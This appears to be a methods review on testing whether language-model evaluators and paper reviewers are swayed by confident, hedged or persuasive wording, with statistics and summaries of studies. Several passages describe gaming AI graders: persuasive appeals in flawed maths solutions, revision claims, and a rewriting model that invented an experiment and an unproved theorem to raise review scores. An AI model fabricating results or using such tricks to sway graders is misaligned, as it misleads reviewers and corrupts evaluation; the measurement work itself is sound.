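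The control for a rewrite or a word swap should be a plain paraphrase that changes about as many words, because larger edits flip more decisions. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of decisions that flipped on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Their software therefore requests up to 50 paraphrases of each text to find one whose share of changed tokens is within half a percentage point of the target.

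Comparing a wording change with a paraphrase can overturn a conclusion. Yang and colleagues re-examined a study of two Llama models' medical decisions, in which the changes included added uncertainty ("maybe", "I think") and more colourful language. Of 24 combinations of change, decision and model, 14 had a larger effect than run-to-run noise, but 12 of those were indistinguishable from paraphrasing. Across five ways of measuring the effect, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language with the smaller model. The study used only 100 cases, and some of the paraphrases may have altered the meaning, which would make the control too strict. Finding an effect no larger than a paraphrase's therefore does not show that there is no effect. Still, comparing favourable wording only with run-to-run noise is an incomplete test.

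The third control is opposite wording. If praise raises the score, criticism should lower it, and both versions should be compared with one that has neither. Xu and colleagues' results for one Llama model show why the plain version matters. A note that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful lowered its score by an average of 1.56 points. A note that 92% found it helpful also lowered the score, by about 0.46. Comparing only the two notes would show a 1.1-point advantage for favourable wording, but not that both notes lowered the score.

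The same logic applies to features already in a text. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept an explanation of a reward model's preference only if adding the feature raises the weaker response's score and removing it lowers the stronger response's score. For one reward model, 46% of GPT-4o's suggested explanations passed the first check, 44% passed the second, and 36% passed both.

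### Checking that the content survived

Human raters can judge whether two versions mean the same thing, but they don't always settle the question. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning but disagreed about which claims it had changed. A high rate of agreement can hide this kind of disagreement. If two raters each flag 5 of 100 pairs but never the same pair, they still agree on 90% of the pairs. It is safer to have two people read every pair, or a random sample if there are too many, and to repeat the analysis without any pair that either of them flagged.

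Factual-consistency models, which estimate how well one text supports the claims in another, are a cheaper option. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used AlignScore, which has a maximum score of 1. Their confident papers scored 0.965 against the originals and their hedged papers scored 0.895. When they deleted the hedges and boosters before checking, the hedged papers' score rose to 0.935. The check had therefore counted some of the deliberate changes in wording as changes in content. That may be correct for hedges, since "may work" and "works" are different claims.

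Many studies use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Macharla Vasu and colleagues' hedged papers scored 0.998, even though the rewriting increased hedges from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words.

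A score this high doesn't prove that the two versions mean the same thing. An embedding mostly reflects what a passage is about, so it can catch a rewrite that changes the subject, but it is a poor test of certainty or negation. "The filter removes lead", "the filter may remove lead" and "the filter does not remove lead" are all about the same thing. Averaging then hides differences that the embeddings do detect. If 99 of a paper's 100 passages are unchanged and the last, which contains the main conclusion, scores only 0.8, the average is still 0.998.

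Any automatic check needs its own test. The tester can change a number, reverse a conclusion or widen a claim from one group of patients to all patients, and see whether the check detects the change. The evaluator should get the same test, because one that gave every text a 7 would pass any test of favourable wording. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a valid evaluator must both ignore surface changes and respond to real changes in a claim's scope, and finds that evaluators are much better at the first.

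### From scores to a measured shift

Xu and colleagues state the condition for an unbiased evaluator as

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

Here x is the input, T is a change that preserves its content, s is the score and E is the average over repeated runs. The average scores for x and T(x) should be equal, although individual scores will differ because of noise. If the change conveys information, the tester compares the difference with the shift expected in advance instead of with zero.

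For each text, the tester averages the favourable version's scores over several runs and subtracts the other version's average. The mean of these *paired differences* is the wording shift. Pairing removes the differences between texts, which are far larger than the differences between versions. If one essay's score rises from 3.1 to 3.3 and another's from 8.0 to 8.2, both show a shift of 0.2, even though the essays score about five points apart. The tester then calculates the control's shift in the same way and subtracts it from the wording shift.

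Every run should be a fresh conversation, with the order of versions shuffled and the model and settings fixed. The text should also reach the model the same way each time. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 an exam answer with and without a filename naming Claude as the author. That filename raised the average mark from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was in a prompt sent through one service. In a different setup, the marks were nearly identical (5.57 and 5.58), and when the model opened an uploaded file, the filename lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49.

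Collecting scores from several evaluators is no substitute for testing matched versions. Shin and Sala prove this for a simple model in which every score depends on a text's quality and on one irrelevant feature, such as polish. If both vary in the same way across texts, swapping their roles leaves the pattern of scores unchanged. Even unlimited data then can't show whether the evaluators agree about quality or polish, but changing the polish while keeping the quality fixed can.

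**Flips.** For yes/no verdicts and pairwise choices, the *gross flip rate* is the share of items whose verdict changes in either direction. The *net flip rate* is the share accepted only in the favourable version minus the share accepted only in the other. In the earlier example of 100 papers, 10 verdicts changed to acceptance and 8 to rejection, so the gross rate is 18% and the net rate is 2%. Some verdicts change by chance, so Lukassen and colleagues send each original prompt twice and subtract the share that change on repetition. If 12% change with the favourable phrase and 4% change when the original prompt is repeated, the excess is 8 percentage points. The typical decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests before this correction, but in only three after it, because the decision model's verdicts changed less often by chance.

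A test of favourable wording needs both the excess, which measures how susceptible verdicts are to the wording, and the net rate, which measures how much the wording helps the text. Like the excess, Yang and colleagues' comparison of flip rates doesn't show the direction of the changes. A favourable phrase might flip no more verdicts than a paraphrase does, but nearly all of its flips could be towards acceptance.

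Flip rates also miss changes too small to alter the verdict. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender flipped only 0.7% more answers than paraphrasing did, but it steadily moved the model's underlying preference in the stereotyped direction. If the evaluator gives scores or probabilities, the tester should analyse those too.

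The tester can use a **sign test** to check whether more texts moved up than down. The tester counts each text once, drops the ties and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. A split of 10 to 8 is unremarkable, with a probability of about 0.81. If all 18 changed verdicts had gone towards acceptance, the probability would be less than 1 in 100,000. Ryu and colleagues use this calculation to compare changes from a neutral verdict to a biased one with changes in the reverse direction. The sign test makes few assumptions, but it does not account for the size of the changes.

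**Cohen's d** expresses a shift in standard deviations, so that studies with different scales can be compared. However, authors divide by different standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for scores across texts and 0.4 for the paired differences, a shift of 0.2 points is a d of 0.13 using the first and 0.5 using the second. A reader therefore needs to know which standard deviation was used and the shift in points. For product recommendations, Buecheler and colleagues instead measure a phrase's strength as a price.

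### How many runs and how many texts

For a single text, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

σ is the standard deviation of repeated scores, and δ is the smallest shift worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ. The factor of 2 is there because both averages are noisy.

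With σ = 0.5, detecting a shift of 0.4 points takes 2 × 0.25 × 7.84/0.16 = 24.5, or about 25 runs per version. Detecting a shift of 0.1 points takes 392 runs per version, because a shift a quarter of the size needs sixteen times as many. Popov used the same formula with a 90% chance of detection, which replaces 0.84 with 1.28. A pilot study had given σ = 0.536, so detecting a 0.1-point difference between two labels took about 600 runs per label, or 152 for each of four documents.

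More runs make the answer more precise for those particular texts and do little to show what would happen with others. Statisticians call repeated scores of one text a cluster. They resemble one another, so 152 scores of one essay aren't equivalent to scores of 152 essays. The standard error of the average shift, which indicates its likely distance from the true value, is

√(τ²/m + 2σ²/(mn))

where m is the number of texts, n is the number of runs per version and τ is the standard deviation of the true shift from text to text. Suppose τ is 0.3 and σ is 0.5. Four texts with 152 runs each give a standard error of 0.15. Fifty texts with 12 runs each cost slightly less and give 0.05. An analysis that ignored the clustering would report 0.03 for the four texts and make the result look five times as precise as it is.

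The analysis should therefore treat each text, with all its versions, as one unit. Lukassen and colleagues calculate their margins of error by repeatedly resampling the items, keeping all versions of an item together. Texts can also form clusters. In a second study, Popov had three models each write one text from each of 30 briefs, and counted the 30 briefs as units instead of the 90 texts.

Testing many phrases also increases the risk of false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, a tester who tries 20 useless phrases should expect one to appear to work. Yang and colleagues divide the threshold by the number of tests in each group, so in a group of 12 tests, a result needs a p-value below about 0.004 to count as significant.

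### Claiming that there is no effect

A shift that isn't statistically significant may be zero, or the test may have been too small to detect it. An *equivalence test* can distinguish these cases. Before collecting data, the tester chooses a margin, the largest shift that would be too small to matter. If the margin is 0.2 points, the tester then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2. This is the same as rejecting, at the 5% level, both a shift of +0.2 or higher and a shift of −0.2 or lower.

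Three tests might all estimate a shift of 0.05 points but support different conclusions, depending on the interval around the estimate. An interval from −0.03 to 0.13 supports the claim of no meaningful effect, one from −0.30 to 0.40 supports no claim, and one from 0.02 to 0.08 shows a real effect that is too small to matter. Showing equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a shift. With σ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, showing equivalence for one text takes about 428 runs per version, even if the true shift is zero.

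Lukassen and colleagues use a similar rule with a margin of 5 percentage points. They report a bias if the whole 95% interval for the excess is above the margin, no bias if it is all below, and "unclear" otherwise. Solar Decide had the fewest confirmed biases of the eight decision models, but it changed about a tenth of its verdicts when the researchers repeated a prompt, and this noise left seven of its twelve tests unclear. A table listing only the significant results would have made it look like the safest choice.

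### Common errors

Averaging only the cases where scores rose produces an apparent effect from noise alone. If two versions are identical and repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, half of the differences between single runs will be positive, and those will average about 0.56 points.

Choosing types of wording by their results has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues report that positive cues raised one Llama model's scores by 0.24 points on average, and they state that this covers only the five types that raised scores. In their full data, the average for those five is about 0.23, and it falls to about 0.07 when the two types that lowered scores are included. The correction strengthens their main conclusion, that negative cues have much larger effects than positive ones. But anyone who took 0.24 as the average effect of favourable wording would overstate it more than threefold.

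An essay that already has 10 out of 10 can't gain from praise, though it can lose from criticism. If many texts score near the top, favourable wording will seem to have little effect and unfavourable wording a large one. To check for this, Xu and colleagues told the evaluators to mark strictly. The average score fell from about 8.5 to 5.5, but the asymmetry remained. Popov deliberately chose texts that were "not very good", and all 10,944 marks fell between 2.5 and 6.8.

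Yes/no verdicts have a ceiling too, because a paper that is certain to be accepted can't flip towards acceptance. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that a decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. The flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many borderline items the tester includes.

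**Generalising from one document.** Popov's first study used four unpublished texts: a piece on junior chess, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an exam answer and part of a book. Three models marked each one out of 10 for writing quality, 152 times under each of six filenames. The filename appeared as text in the prompt, and only the supposed author changed, as in "Document", "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Claude".

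Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave documents labelled as Claude's 0.10 points less, on average, than documents labelled as a rival model's. That average combines large effects in opposite directions: the Claude label raised the exam answer's score by 0.75 points and lowered the book's by 0.56. Gemini 4 Argon scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher with the name Chen than with Sergey, but the book 0.35 points higher with Sergey. With so many runs, each of these results is far beyond noise. Two testers who each used only one of the documents would therefore have reached firm but opposite conclusions.

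Popov separates a label's bias into two components. The *persistent bias* is the label's average effect across documents, and the *document-specific bias* is how far its effect on a particular document departs from that average. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the persistent bias had a standard deviation of 0.11 and the document-specific bias 0.22. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the persistent bias accounts for 0.11²/(0.11² + 0.22²), or about 20%, of the total variance.

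The first study's four documents were too few to estimate the persistent share precisely, and its plausible range ran from about 10% to 88%. The second study therefore used 90 texts written by language models, with eight filenames and 12 runs each. The persistent share was 64% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 63% for Gemini 4 Argon and 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These estimates are close to the first study's but much more certain.

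These filenames name an author and don't praise the text, so the shares may differ for favourable wording, but the same method applies. A tester can report the average shift and its spread across texts, after subtracting the part of the spread that run-to-run noise would produce. An average near zero with a wide spread means the wording favours some authors and harms others, which matters to an applicant with a single paper.

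## Confident and hedged versions of the same research paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues applied many of these methods to long documents. They took 504 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, and had six language models review a confident and a hedged version of each. All six gave the confident versions better reviews. Most of the difference seems to come from the models penalising hedging rather than rewarding confidence, and some of that penalty may be justified.

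### Making the versions

The researchers drew 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of the conference's 21 subject areas. They removed the authors' names and everything after the reference list. Claude Opus 5 then rewrote each section of a paper without seeing the other sections, so that it had less opportunity to add material.

Under the instructions, the confident version had to use fewer hedges, more boosters (words that express certainty) and leave less explicit room for other interpretations, while the hedged version had to do the opposite. Both had to keep the same claims, results, numbers, citations and technical terms, and stay roughly the same length. They also had to avoid sounding promotional or self-deprecating, respectively, and keep the original strength of statements about other people's research.

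The researchers illustrate the rewriting with passages from their own article:

| Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| "the rewrite should preserve the scientific content" | "the rewrite preserves the scientific content" | "the rewrite should, as far as possible, preserve the scientific content" |
| papers "also differ in their research content" | papers "invariably differ in their research content" | papers "tend also to differ in their research content" |
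| "decision flips are largely balanced" | "decision flips are largely balanced" | "decision flips appear to be largely balanced" |

These examples show how hard the rules are to follow. In the first row, the original states a requirement, the confident version reads as though the rewrite meets it, and the hedged version relaxes it. In the second row, "invariably" and "tend to" describe different frequencies.

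The content checks were all automatic. Besides computing the similarity scores described earlier, the researchers counted how many sentences stayed exactly the same: 80.2% in the confident versions and 71.9% in the hedged ones. Deleting every listed hedge and booster before comparing raised the hedged figure only to 73.9%, so about a quarter of the hedged versions' sentences differed from the originals in some other way. Some of these differences are grammatical, since deleting "appear" from "appear to be balanced" doesn't restore the original "are balanced".

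### Scores and decisions

Three of the reviewing models were commercial (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and three had weights that anyone can download (Gemma 3, Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7). The researchers chose models whose training data ended before 2026, so that none could have learned which papers the conference accepted. Each model reviewed each version once, without seeing the other version, and gave an overall rating from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as an acceptance. They estimated how much results varied between runs by having each model review ten of the papers ten times.

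| Model | Rated higher: confident / hedged | Mean rating: confident / hedged | Accepted only if confident / only if hedged | Net flip rate | Noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% / 8% | 3.62 / 3.48 | 5.6% / 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% / 6% | 4.58 / 4.17 | 21.0% / 2.8% | 18.2% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% / 27% | 4.74 / 4.52 | 15.1% / 10.1% | 5.0% | 1.24 |
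| Gemma 3 | 52% / 9% | 7.24 / 6.73 | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% / 10% | 8.02 / 7.71 | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.49 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% / 19% | 6.12 / 5.34 | 19.6% / 7.9% | 11.7% | 0.85 |

All six preferences are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 106 papers only in the confident version and 14 only in the hedged version, a net gain of 92 acceptances for confident wording. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed its verdict on slightly more papers (25.2%, against 23.8% for Claude), but its changes mostly cancelled out.

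Most of Gemini's changed verdicts are probably noise. Gemini also changed 22.0% of its verdicts between two other versions of the same papers, which differed in how native-like the English was, but the net flip rate there was only 0.2%. Gemini does favour confident wording on average, but the effect is very hard to detect in any one paper. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the average shift on a single paper would take about 500 reviews of each version from Gemini, compared with about 22 from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

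Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL almost never changed a verdict, because they rated nearly everything far above the threshold. A tester who counted only changed verdicts would have missed Gemma's half-point shift in ratings, which is larger than Claude's.

The two ratings differed by at most one point in 85% of pairs, so the averages don't come from a few extreme cases. With every model, the confident version won more often both among papers the conference had accepted and among those it had rejected, and the difference was significant in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

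The review instructions might have encouraged the penalty for hedging, since they told the models not to give "unwarranted benefit of the doubt" to vague sections. The researchers tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 126 papers. Under the full instructions, it rated the confident version higher for 36% of papers and the hedged version higher for 4%. Under a shorter prompt without that warning, the figures were 35% and 4%.

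The models also scored clarity, soundness, significance and evidence separately, and these scores are harder to justify than the overall ratings. A reviewer could reasonably find a heavily hedged paper less clear, but only three models gave the confident versions significantly higher marks for clarity. All six gave them higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence. The evidence criterion asked whether the experiments convincingly supported the claims. Cautious claims need less support than bold ones, so the hedged versions should have scored at least as well on evidence.

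### Native-like and non-native-like English

The researchers used the same procedure to test whether the models favour native-like English. Claude Opus 5 wrote a native-like version of each paper, with a wider vocabulary and more varied expressions and sentence structures, and a non-native-like version with a narrower range of all three. For example, where one version of a sentence has "rests on", the other has "is based on". The non-native-like version was still grammatical.

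Four of the models gave the native-like versions higher marks for clarity, but no model significantly preferred either version in its overall rating. GPT-5.5 rated the native-like version higher overall for 17% of papers and the non-native-like version higher for 14%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 19% and 21%.

The researchers checked that their test could detect an effect by telling the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style and repeating the comparison on 126 papers. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the native-like version for 44% of papers and the other version for 10%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 3 also showed significant preferences for native-like English.

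The check failed for Qwen3 VL, whose preference of 28% to 17% wasn't significant, and for GLM 4.7, which split evenly at 37% each. This makes their original null results less convincing. But both models had scored the native-like versions higher on clarity, so they could apparently detect the difference and may not have followed the instruction.

The planted bias was also strong, so detecting it doesn't prove that the test would catch a weak one. GPT-5.5's three-point lead for native-like papers has a margin of error of about five points, so the true lead could be about eight points. GPT-5.5 also accepted 31 papers only in the native-like version and 15 only in the other version. If wording had no effect, a sign test would give a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time, which is weak evidence at most because six models were tested.

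Any effect of native-like wording is small compared with that of hedging. The researchers combined the two kinds of rewriting on 126 papers and compared native-like, hedged versions with non-native-like, confident ones. All six models preferred the non-native-like, confident version more often, and the preference was significant for four of them.

### A penalty for hedging or a reward for confidence

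Comparing the confident versions with the hedged ones can't show which rewrite changed the score. The rewriting was also uneven, raising hedges from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words in the hedged versions but boosters only from 1.9 to 3.2 in the confident ones. The originals also had few hedges to remove when making the confident versions.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore had the models review the original papers too. All six models rated the hedged versions significantly lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated them significantly lower.

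The comparison with the unmodified originals is flawed because Claude Opus 5 was instructed to remove every mention of an appendix from its rewrites, while the originals kept theirs. A model reading an original might give the authors credit for proofs and details in an appendix it couldn't see. The non-native-like versions are a better baseline because the same model wrote them under the same rule, and they contain about as many hedges (1.5 per 1,000 words) and boosters (1.6) as the originals.

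| Model | Original | Non-native-like | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

Compared with this baseline, confident wording raised scores by about 0.1 points at most, while hedging lowered them by 0.1 to 0.8. Gemini scored the confident versions lower than the originals, but this is weak evidence about the effect of confidence, because its average fell by more than half a point when Claude Opus 5 rewrote the papers, even if the rewrite didn't change how confident they sounded.

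Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, found the same pattern with two model reviewers and papers submitted to ICLR a year earlier. Cautious versions scored 0.39 points lower than the originals on average, while bold versions scored about the same.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of hedges and boosters more directly by using software to add or remove listed words in the finished versions. Three models reviewed the edited versions of all 504 papers. The table shows the share of papers for which each model rated the edited version higher or lower than the unedited one.

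| Edit | GPT-5.5: higher / lower | Claude Sonnet 4.6: higher / lower | Gemini 3.5 Flash: higher / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters removed from confident version | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
| Hedges added to confident version | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
| Boosters added to hedged version | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

Removing boosters changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings. Adding hedges lowered all three models' ratings, as expected if the models penalise hedging, but adding boosters to the hedged versions lowered the ratings too. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, adding boosters lowered ratings about as much as adding hedges did, even though the software inserted only a third as many words.

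These models may rate a text lower when it mixes certainty with doubt. Or the words inserted by rule may make sentences awkward, which could also explain part of the drop when the software added hedges. Of the three models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its ratings much more in response to hedges than to boosters. The comparison of complete rewrites is therefore better evidence for a hedging penalty, because a language model had fitted the hedges into the sentences.

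### Whether the hedges changed the meaning

If the hedged papers made weaker claims, some of the penalty could be fair. The hedged papers had a factual-consistency score of 0.895, and deleting the hedges and boosters closed only part of the gap with the confident versions. The rest of the gap might come from remaining differences in grammar or from real changes in what the papers said, and these can't be told apart using the score.

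The examples suggest that at least some of the meaning changed. In one hedged sentence, the authors write that their decision flips "appear to be" balanced, although they could simply count them, and a careful reviewer might wonder what is wrong with the data. In another, they "attempt to assess" something that they evaluate in the original, which leaves open whether they succeeded. Claude Opus 5 had no reason to doubt these points when it added the hedges, but the reviewing models had no way to detect this, and in a genuine submission a hedge can be evidence of a problem.

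That defence is only partly convincing. The rewriting rules kept the numbers and results the same, so the reviewing models could check most of the claims themselves. Doubt about a method's results doesn't explain why all six models gave the hedged versions lower marks for significance as well as soundness.

It is also unclear how much ordinary caution would hurt a paper's evaluation, since few people add nine times as many hedges. The software edits raised the confident versions to only 7.0 hedges per 1,000 words, about half the 13.6 in the hedged versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still preferred the unedited confident version to the edited one by 39% to 6%, almost the same as its preference over the fully hedged version (40% to 6%). Unless awkward sentences in the edited versions were responsible, most of the penalty occurs well before a paper reaches 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words. A test with several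 levels of hedging, all written by a language model and checked by people, would give a clearer answer.

### Why a general rewrite doesn't isolate wording

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested whether authors could raise a model reviewer's score by having another model rewrite their paper, without doing any new research. Two GPT models rewrote 60 ICLR papers, at about $0.25 per rewrite, and three models reviewed the papers before and after rewriting. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, the average score rose by 0.45 on a ten-point scale.

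This is good evidence that authors can game such reviews, but it doesn't measure the effect of favourable wording. The rewriting model had access to an earlier model-written review of the paper, so it could respond to specific criticisms. Baumann and colleagues examined five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point and found that most of the changes were stylistic. But the model had added an invented experiment and accuracy figures to one paper, and a theorem that the original didn't prove to another. Such additions could have raised the scores regardless of the wording.

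On average, the rewriting added 52 hedging words to a paper and removed 29, while it added about 34 emphatic words and removed 23. The papers had a larger net gain in hedging words than in emphatic ones, yet their scores rose. Hedging could still carry a penalty, because so much else changed at the same time, but the result shows why a higher score after a general rewrite can't be credited to a more confident tone.

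More polished prose alone probably doesn't explain the rise either. In the 504-paper experiment, no model scored the native-like rewrites more than about 0.1 points above the originals on average, and some scored them well below. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and the missing appendix references may have lowered the rewrites' scores.

### Human reviewers and academic style

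Macharla Vasu and colleagues didn't show the confident and hedged versions to human reviewers, so their experiment can't show whether people would have penalised the hedges less than the models did. They compared the models' ratings of the original papers with the conference's human reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human scores but also had the highest net flip rate. A model can therefore agree well with people on ordinary papers and still be easily swayed by hedging.

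There is little evidence on how human reviewers respond to style. Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, asked scholars to rate the scientific quality of four short abstracts. They made versions in non-standard English by having abstracts translated into Chinese and back, then editing them to be understandable but clearly unconventional. One version refers to "development of the tone in bilingual child".

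In the planned analysis, the non-standard abstracts received lower ratings (p = 0.048), but that result is fragile. Only 53 people rated any abstracts, and excluding the 16 who didn't finish raised the p-value to 0.184. Because of a survey error, two of the four abstracts never appeared in non-standard English. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call the results statistically inconclusive.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that people are more biased than the models. The human study used noticeably ungrammatical English, but the non-native-like papers in the 504-paper experiment were grammatical. A fair comparison would give people and models the same texts.

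*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) comes closer to comparing people and models on the same work. Kousha and Thelwall studied 99,277 journal articles from the UK's 2021 Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment in which experts grade university research. Three ChatGPT models scored each article from its title and abstract, and the researchers correlated these scores with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses sentence length and syllables per word to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs.

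More complex abstracts tended to get higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of 34 subject areas, but higher expert scores in only 9. In six areas, including some in the humanities, experts gave lower scores to departments whose articles had more complex abstracts. The assessment didn't publish scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article its department's average. This probably makes the link between expert scores and complexity look weaker than it is.

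For 500 articles in each of six health and life-science areas, they instead used individual scores estimated by Thelwall. In clinical medicine, the correlation with complexity was 0.329 for ChatGPT and 0.124 for Thelwall's scores. This compares ChatGPT with one person's judgement rather than with the official panels.

The study is also correlational, as its authors stress. Abstracts with long words may describe more technical research, and ChatGPT's higher scores may reflect the research rather than the words. The 504-paper experiment gives some support to this explanation, because the native-like versions were slightly more complex than the non-native-like ones but got no higher overall ratings. However, the difference in complexity was small, and the models in that experiment read whole papers, which contain more information than abstracts.

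## Praise, appeals and labels attached to an unchanged answer

Making a paper sound more confident or more cautious can change what it claims. Attaching a phrase to a finished answer avoids this problem, though the phrase may still add information.

Xu and colleagues took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, ranging from primary-school maths to graduate-level science, and had one of six language models answer each. They then made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer for each of seven kinds of cue. Seven evaluators scored the versions from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change in score from the plain answer.

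| Evaluator | Favourable cues | Unfavourable cues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.24 | −0.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.18 | −0.94 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.15 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.10 | −0.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.08 | −0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.07 | −0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.02 | −0.36 |

The gains for the last three models are not statistically significant. The favourable averages again leave out the two kinds of cue that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores. Unfavourable cues had a much larger effect on every model.

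### One cue that worked and one that backfired

The averages hide large differences between cues. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, whose average score for the plain answers was 5.84:

| Kind of cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | "carefully revised and professionally refined" | +0.77 | Raw AI output that nobody has reviewed | −0.57 |
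| Tone | Scholarly, neutral vocabulary | +0.17 | Emotional, scornful language | −0.07 |
| Length | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | A shortened answer | −0.60 |
| Citations | An invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 |
| Source | "GPT-4:" | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" | −0.38 |
| Author's identity | An LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | A known extremist | −0.94 |
| Reviewers' opinion | 92% found it helpful | −0.46 | 87% found it unhelpful | −1.56 |

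Only the claim of careful revision raised scores by much. The favourable tone, which the researchers call "sentiment", is academic wording rather than praise. In their example, a man lying on moss becomes a man "situated" on moss, and the forest becomes a "forest biome". The gain of 0.17 is therefore evidence about academic vocabulary, not enthusiasm.

The revision claim added 1.15 points on graduate-level science questions but only 0.41 on primary-school maths. An attached phrase may matter more when the answer is hard to check, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways. The overall size of the effect is uncertain. In a later experiment by Xu and colleagues, the same note shifted Llama's distribution of scores by only 0.38 points, which means the average changed by at most that much. This is hard to reconcile with the larger effect found earlier unless the note affected scores for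 the texts in the later experiment much less.

The claim of majority approval lowered Llama's scores on all nine benchmarks. The model might treat an unsupported boast as a bad sign, or it might mark down any answer with a stray note at the end. A neutral note would help distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include one. For all seven kinds of cue, the favourable version scored higher than the unfavourable one, so the meaning of the cue matters. It is less clear how much of each change comes from the mere presence of a cue.

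Xu and colleagues argue that the score drops are over-reactions, because graduate students who compared plain answers with cued ones rated them as equivalent. But the students saw both versions and could tell that the answer was the same, whereas the evaluator was given only one version at a time. A fairer comparison would show each person only one version. The prompts published with the study also have a place for the answer but none for the question. If the evaluator was given only an explanation ending in "the answer is (B)", without the question or the options, it had unusually little to judge, and a note about quality would have been a larger part of its evidence.

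### Persuasive sentences in wrong maths solutions

What an evaluator should do is easier to decide in maths, since an expert's endorsement doesn't correct an arithmetic mistake. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write deliberately flawed solutions to up to 100 questions from each of six maths benchmarks. They added a persuasive sentence to each solution and asked 14 evaluators, the newest from 2025, to score it from 0 to 5.

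The researchers tested seven techniques, with five sentences for each. The table covers four of the evaluators (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Qwen 2.5 models) on the six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases per technique. The third column averages only the cases where the score rose, which is how they report their gains. The last column also includes the cases where it fell.

| Technique | Cases where the score rose | Average gain in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
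|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the evaluator gave similar solutions high marks | 22 | 3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity: the author's care deserves a fair response | 23 | 2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity: a logical model will agree with this reasoning | 20 | 2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority: a maths expert checked the solution | 18 | 2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery: the evaluator is perceptive | 16 | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority: 93% of people agree | 11 | 1.4% | −0.7% |
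| Pity: the author did their best in difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.9% | −1.0% |

Appeals to majority opinion and to pity raised the score in fewer than half the cases and lowered it on average, so the reported gains of 1.4% and 0.9% are misleading. Even the best technique raised scores by only 3.2%, or roughly 0.1 points out of 5, since the flawed solutions averaged about 3.5 without persuasion.

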